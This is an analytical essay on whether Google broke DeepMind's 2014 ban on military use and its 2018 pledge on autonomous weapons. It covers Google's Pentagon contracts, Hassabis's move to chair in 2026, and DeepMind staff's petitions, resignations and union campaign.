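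Hassabis may not have wanted to stop the contract. He had said in 2025 that he did not think he had compromised on military work. If he had changed his mind since 2014, his influence could no longer protect the original condition, however much Google's leaders trusted him. Changing a written ban would at least have required the parties to agree to new wording, and an outside holder could have refused.

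Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign if Google signed the contract, and he made the case to him over lunch. Turner believes such a threat could have stopped the contract, but he is only guessing that Dean never made it. He concludes that society cannot count on well-meaning people to stand firm at the decisive moment, and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve. DeepMind's founders had asked for something similar and failed because Google could refuse, so Turner's conclusion is more useful to legislators and people still negotiating a sale than to people already inside the company.

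### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, two months after Turner left, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He now oversees development of the Gemini models, research on future systems and the Gemini app.

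Google presents the change as a chance for Hassabis to do more important work. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that the decision was his and that he wanted time for "the big picture". He would work closely with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu. He gave long-term strategy and faster scientific breakthroughs as his reasons in a public post quoted in AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

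Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought the lab had lost some independence because it lacked its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research freedom.

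Some reporting supports Google's claim that nobody forced Hassabis out. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with his thinking, he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. The Information argued that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Staff who noticed reporting lines moving away from Hassabis may have been seeing the same handover.

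But even a voluntary, gradual handover is a problem for the argument from trust. If Hassabis had been giving up daily control for a year, he was probably already less involved in decisions about particular models and customers. A safeguard that depends on one executive's influence can weaken simply because he would rather do science. DeepMind Health's reviewers raised a similar worry in 2018, when they asked what would happen to the company's promises under a new chief executive.

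The new role could also make Hassabis more useful on safety. He has more time to think about AGI and still works with Pichai, who makes the final decisions. He might therefore have more influence on a few large questions and less on routine releases. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years and may share many of Hassabis's views. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that it had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

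According to the published messages, Hassabis has an advisory role on models and research. The messages don't mention any power for the chair to delay a release or refuse a customer, so he may have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai each time. A sale agreement could have given those powers to whoever was chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu would then have received them with the job.

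## Deciding whether a condition has been broken

Alex Turner complained that Google DeepMind's leaders had too little influence, and also wrote that the lab "broke its founding promise", meaning the ban on military use that Google reportedly accepted when it bought DeepMind in 2014. People who make this accusation often treat three different claims as one: that Google breached a contract, that DeepMind broke a public pledge, and that Google changed its policy.

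Proving that a company changed its policy takes different evidence from proving that it broke a contract. Anyone can prove a policy change by comparing two published documents, but companies are normally free to change their policies. Dropping a public pledge can damage a company's reputation, though usually nobody can sue over it. A breach of contract can lead to damages or an injunction, but proving the breach requires the text of the contract, and Google's agreement with DeepMind is secret.

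### What Google promised in public

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage as part of its targeting work, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). It then published its first AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others injure them. They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

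The principles allowed a good deal of military work, such as software for ordering spare parts. They were also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The exclusion covered a technology's "implementation", meaning how someone uses it, as well as its principal purpose. Google could have argued that the principles let it supply Gemini to an army because the model's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, but an army that used Gemini to choose targets would probably have brought it within the exclusion.

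In the same year, DeepMind separately signed a public pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons". Hassabis, Shane Legg and Jeff Dean signed as individuals. The pledge covers fewer weapons than the principles did, because it applies only to those that can select and attack people on their own. But it covers more kinds of conduct, since a company can support a weapon without designing or deploying it.

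On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that no longer excluded weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing them, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In a later interview he claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles".

Turner thinks the two claims cannot both be true. The two published versions of Google's policy prove that it changed, because Google replaced a list of forbidden uses with a judgement it would make each time. The most charitable reading of Hassabis's remark is that Google still applies the same general test. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports the company's position that the benefits of its work must outweigh the risks and costs, and that it considers both before signing a contract with a government.

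### The agreements with the Pentagon

Five months after the revision, Google signed a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed similar ones. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, a US news site, obtained by suing the government. Officials had blacked out much of the text, but the documents still show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This is unusually good evidence for testing whether a ban on military use has been broken, because the parties wrote the purpose into the contract.

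In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

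Google's classified agreement is not public, but press reports quote parts of it. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release it. The agreement states that Google's technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Lawyers who want to create a duty normally write "must not" or "shall not", because "should not" can express merely a hope. The experts Nolan cites concluded that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect these limits.

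Two other reported terms reduce Google's control. The Korean journalist 김, in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회*, cites a report by The Information that Google has no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove any safeguards in its models that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract offered at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, but warned that clauses OpenAI had not published might undermine it.

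Google told reporters that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that in October, after more staff had resigned, a spokesperson said Google follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts". Both statements could be true under the reported terms. They describe what Google believes and what it checks before signing, but they don't give it a way to stop a particular use afterwards.

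### Five questions about the 2014 ban

To decide whether Google broke its contract with DeepMind, a court would ask what the parties promised, whether the promise still bound Google, which technology it covered, what Google did, and whether the claimant had the right to sue. The claim would fail if any of the answers went against the claimant. Google's public promises don't decide whether it broke the contract.

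Accounts of the original wording differ. Turner gives a particularly broad version, quoting Hassabis as saying that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Under that wording, a contract to improve military decision-making would very likely break the ban. If the real clause bans only weapons, the Pentagon contracts alone would not prove a breach, and a claimant would have to show what the military did with the models.

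Even a broad promise may have ended. It could have had an end date, or Google could have arranged an amendment with DeepMind, which it controls. The 2025 revision of the AI Principles would not have ended it, because a company can't normally cancel a contract by changing its own published policy. When Hassabis said in 2025 that the company had "updated things", he could have meant the principles, the contract or both. Google's conduct suggests that its lawyers think no ban is in force, but Google might act the same way if the ban were in force and it knew that no outsider could enforce it.

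It is uncertain whether the ban covers Gemini, because Google built the model after merging DeepMind with Google Brain. The phrase "coming out of DeepMind" helps a claimant, since Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Google could reply that the parties meant the London lab that existed in 2014, not the much larger group that later took its name.

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that they were worried Google was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces through its cloud business. If one of those contracts included a system that DeepMind's own staff had built before the merger, that system might make a simpler test case, because Google would have little room to argue that it wasn't DeepMind's technology.

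The evidence that Google broke the ban is strong if the ban covers all military purposes and weak if it covers only weapons. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* points out that the reporting does not establish that Google's models choose battlefield targets. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October 2026, said that Google seemed to see little of how the Pentagon deploys its AI. If he is right, Google may not know whether the Pentagon has used Gemini in a way that would break a ban on weapons.

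Someone must also have standing to sue. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the original contract and gave nobody else a right to enforce the ban, Turner and the former investors could not bring a claim. If someone else does have that right and English law applies, they would normally have until April 2032 to sue over the signing of the classified agreement, or until April 2038 if the contract was a deed.

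A person can find most of these steps likely and still doubt that Google broke the contract. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the parties agreed to a written ban on all military use, a 50% chance that the ban still binds Google, a 70% chance that it covers Gemini, and a 95% chance that the Pentagon contracts break it, where each chance assumes the earlier steps hold. The chance of a breach is then 80% × 50% × 70% × 95%, or about 27%. These figures are only an example, but the three least certain steps all depend on the 2014 agreement and any amendments. Reading those documents would probably settle the first two steps and help a great deal with the third.

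The Intercept could use freedom of information law to get the Pentagon's contracts because the US government is a party to them. That law doesn't cover a private agreement between Google and DeepMind. The agreement would probably become public only if someone leaked it or it came out in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's early emails did in Musk's case. A claimant would also need the full Pentagon contracts and a list of the models Google supplied.

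### The pledge on autonomous weapons

The 2018 pledge is public, so the argument is mostly about what "support" means. Turner thinks the Pentagon agreement appears to violate the pledge, because the military wants autonomous weapons and Google gave up its ability to restrict how the military uses its AI. He also blames the 2025 revision of the principles.

A defender of Google can reply that the company supplies a general-purpose tool, and that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. The military can use Gemini to summarise documents or plan deliveries, and nobody would call that support for autonomous weapons. A Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal also told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. But the pledge covers developing autonomous weapons as well as using them, and an engineer could use Gemini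 to write software for a weapon that can't run Gemini itself.

DeepMind could also argue that it signed the pledge but Google made the agreement with the Pentagon. This defence is fairly weak, since DeepMind's staff build the model that Google supplies.

The clause about human oversight doesn't remove the conflict either. US military policy permits autonomous weapons as long as people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon could therefore consider a weapon properly supervised even though DeepMind had pledged not to support it.

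The best evidence of restraint is Google's withdrawal from a US military contest to develop software that lets one person control a swarm of drones by voice. The contest offered up to $100 million, and a later stage was to cover everything from "launch to termination". Google submitted a proposal on 25 January 2026 and withdrew on 11 February, 김 reports. Company records reviewed by Bloomberg indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. The spokesperson did not answer questions about the review, according to CNews' *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026).

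If the ethics review caused the withdrawal, Google's reviewers can stop a project whose military purpose is obvious from the start. But we can learn little from the contest about the agreement Google signed more than two months later. When a customer may use a model for anything lawful, reviewers have no specific project to examine before the company signs. The Pentagon decides on the uses later, and Google may never hear about them.

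On the public evidence, the agreement is hard to reconcile with the spirit of DeepMind's pledge but does not clearly break it. Proof that DeepMind had knowingly let the military use Gemini to develop or operate a lethal autonomous weapon would establish that the lab broke its pledge. A binding ban on such weapons in the unpublished agreement would be strong evidence that the lab kept it.

Turner thinks people who signed the pledge should explain why staying at Google is consistent with it, explain why they no longer stand by it, or resign. Dean left Google in August 2026, but no public evidence shows that the Pentagon agreement was the reason.

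### What staff asked for and what they got

DeepMind's employees probably had no way to enforce the 2014 ban in court, so they tried to persuade Google to honor it or to make it harder for Google to do military work.

| Action | What staff wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from DeepMind staff, May 2024 | No military access to DeepMind's AI, and a new governance body | No meaningful response, according to an unnamed employee |
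| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | No classified work for the Pentagon | Google signed the agreement |
| Turner's 25-page counterproposal, spring 2026 | Limits in the contract and a body to review military deals | Senior policy staff never replied |
| Union bid, from May 2026 | The 2018 exclusions restored, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds | Google declined voluntary recognition, and the unions applied for a ballot |
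| Criticism of a lifelong non-disparagement clause, autumn 2026 | Removal of the clause | Google relaxed it |

The letter to Pichai had about 600 signatures when Google made the agreement and later reached around 1,000, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. A protest in 2018 ended Google's work on Project Maven, but a former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened tech workers. Google had also closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff could have used to organise. This time Google could also point out that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms.

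Many employees didn't know there was a classified agreement to oppose, because Google never announced it internally. Turner learned of it from a group on the messaging app Signal. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but didn't explicitly mention the agreement.

Turner's counterproposal was modest. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a review body to advise on contracts, with two of its seven seats going to Google Cloud, the division that wanted the sales. The body could have delayed a contract by up to ten days but not blocked it. If Google's leaders overruled the body, the company would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff. Google would also have had to give notice before dissolving the body and reveal any unresolved complaints.

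The design depended heavily on the chief scientist's choice of members. Turner wanted Dean to run the body, but Dean didn't take up the idea, and Dean would have left within five months anyway. Turner also organised a petition to Dean that about 250 colleagues signed, and he persuaded Dean to support Anthropic publicly in its case against the Pentagon. He accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his contract terms but thinks Google could then have turned down the contract.

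Turner left on 9 June 2026. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, also resigned over the military contracts. He said that management had lost its moral compass and that his decision had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Kirsch left in October, followed by Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London whose project used AI to route power through electricity grids. Liguori later said that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). None of these resignations is known to have changed the agreement.

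The union campaign has lasted longer. In a vote of DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union, 98% supported the bid, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The vote excluded staff outside the union, so it doesn't show how the whole London office would vote. After talks with Google failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition in Britain. They asked it to confirm they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

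Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (1 December 2026) that staff would vote soon, but gave no date. Google argues that the union could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. If that is right, staff who won the ballot would still have to get Google to agree to wider talks, perhaps by threatening to strike or leave.

Google made its clearest concession on the non-disparagement clause. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. After staff protested, Google told them it would not apply the clause to former employees. New contracts also no longer restrict what employees can say after they leave, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Employees want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts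 too, because an internal assurance gives them less legal protection.

This concession could make a breach a little easier to discover, since former employees can describe their concerns with less fear of a lawsuit. But a duty not to criticise a company is separate from a duty to keep its secrets, so former employees who had seen the 2014 agreement, or knew how the Pentagon used Gemini, would probably still have to keep the details confidential.
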